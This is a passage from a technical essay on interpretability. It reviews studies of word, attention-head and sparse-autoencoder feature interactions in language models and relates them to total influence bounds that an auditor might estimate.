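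In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of evaluations about tenfold by using the fact that large interactions usually come with smaller ones. When a set of words was among the most important terms, on average more than 80% of the sets obtained by leaving out one of its words were too. Decision trees are good at learning functions of this kind, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of small trees to predict the model's outputs on masked prompts and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full collection of trees on sentiment and on matching images with captions. The method does worse on functions without this hierarchy, such as a parity of five words, which has no smaller terms that could lead the trees to it.

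Two 2026 papers also report that a few interactions dominate, though they study a different kind of interaction, built from ANDs and ORs of words. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a language model's outputs on all masked versions of an input. But 3% of all possible interactions is about 30 for 10 variables and about 31,000 for 20, so the list is short only when there are few variables. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which few interactions matter. One of them is that the network doesn't rely on interactions of extremely high order, which is much of what an auditor would want to establish.

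All these interaction studies describe one prompt at a time. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the input had 128 sentences, and the most important third-order interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. A different question would make different sentences relevant. The results are therefore closer to the theorems in which the relevant variables depend on the input than to Friedgut's theorem, which gives one list for all inputs. The masks also remove about half of the words, which produces text that would rarely occur in normal use.

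### Features inside the network

We can't predict a network's total influence as a function of its features from measurements on words. A parity of 100 bits has total influence 100 as a function of the bits, but if the network has a feature for the answer, its output has total influence 1 as a function of the features. Total influence can also be higher for the features than for the bits. Suppose a single bit activates 1,000 features and the output is their majority vote. The total influence is 1 as a function of the bits, but about 25 as a function of the features if we treat them as independent fair bits.

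Butler and colleagues studied a different kind of internal variable, the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are parallel units that move information between positions in a transformer. They switched off random sets of heads in three neighbouring layers and recorded the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy in the last layers than in the first. When they chose which heads to remove, accounting for interactions left a more accurate model than adding up the heads' separate effects. Lists of these heads based on individual effects are therefore less reliable in later layers.

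*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) comes closest to what an auditor would need. Its method includes or omits each feature of a sparse autoencoder independently at random, then measures what share of the variation in a model's behaviour comes from interactions among more than a chosen number of features. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, adding up the features' separate effects explained more of the variation for the learned features than for rotated versions of them. The learned features are therefore a comparatively good choice of variables. But interactions still mattered, because on five benchmarks, selecting features with a model that included pairwise interactions gave better combinations than selecting them with a model that left those interactions out.

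Their measure has a direct connection to total influence. Let R_k be the share of the variance on sets of more than k features. A set of size |S| counts once in the variance and once in each R_k with k below |S|, so

I(f) = Var(f) · (1 + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …).

If single features accounted for 80% of the variance and pairwise interactions for the other 20%, the total influence would be only 1.2 times the variance. If just 5% of the variance came from interactions among 100 features, the total influence would rise to about 6 times the variance. Measuring only the first few orders of interaction is therefore not enough to show that total influence is low, even if they explain nearly all the variance.

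None of these studies estimates total influence over a full dictionary of features. For rarely active features, the estimate would take far fewer than 20 million flips. The theorems for rare features use resampling influence, and redrawing a feature switches it off as often as it switches it on. The total resampling influence is therefore at most twice the average number of active features that would each change the output if switched off alone. This holds even when features are correlated, provided we redraw each feature from its distribution given the others. If 50 out of a million features are active on each input, an auditor can estimate this bound with 51 evaluations per input, one for the original and one for each active feature.

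The total resampling influence of such a network is therefore at most 100, whatever function the network computes. This is tiny compared with a million features, but it is about seven times log n. The bound also guarantees nothing useful, since a rule that lists all 50 active features already determines the output. The theorems about decision lists could guarantee a simpler rule only if the total influence were much lower, with only one or two of the active features pivotal on average, and the features were nearly independent.
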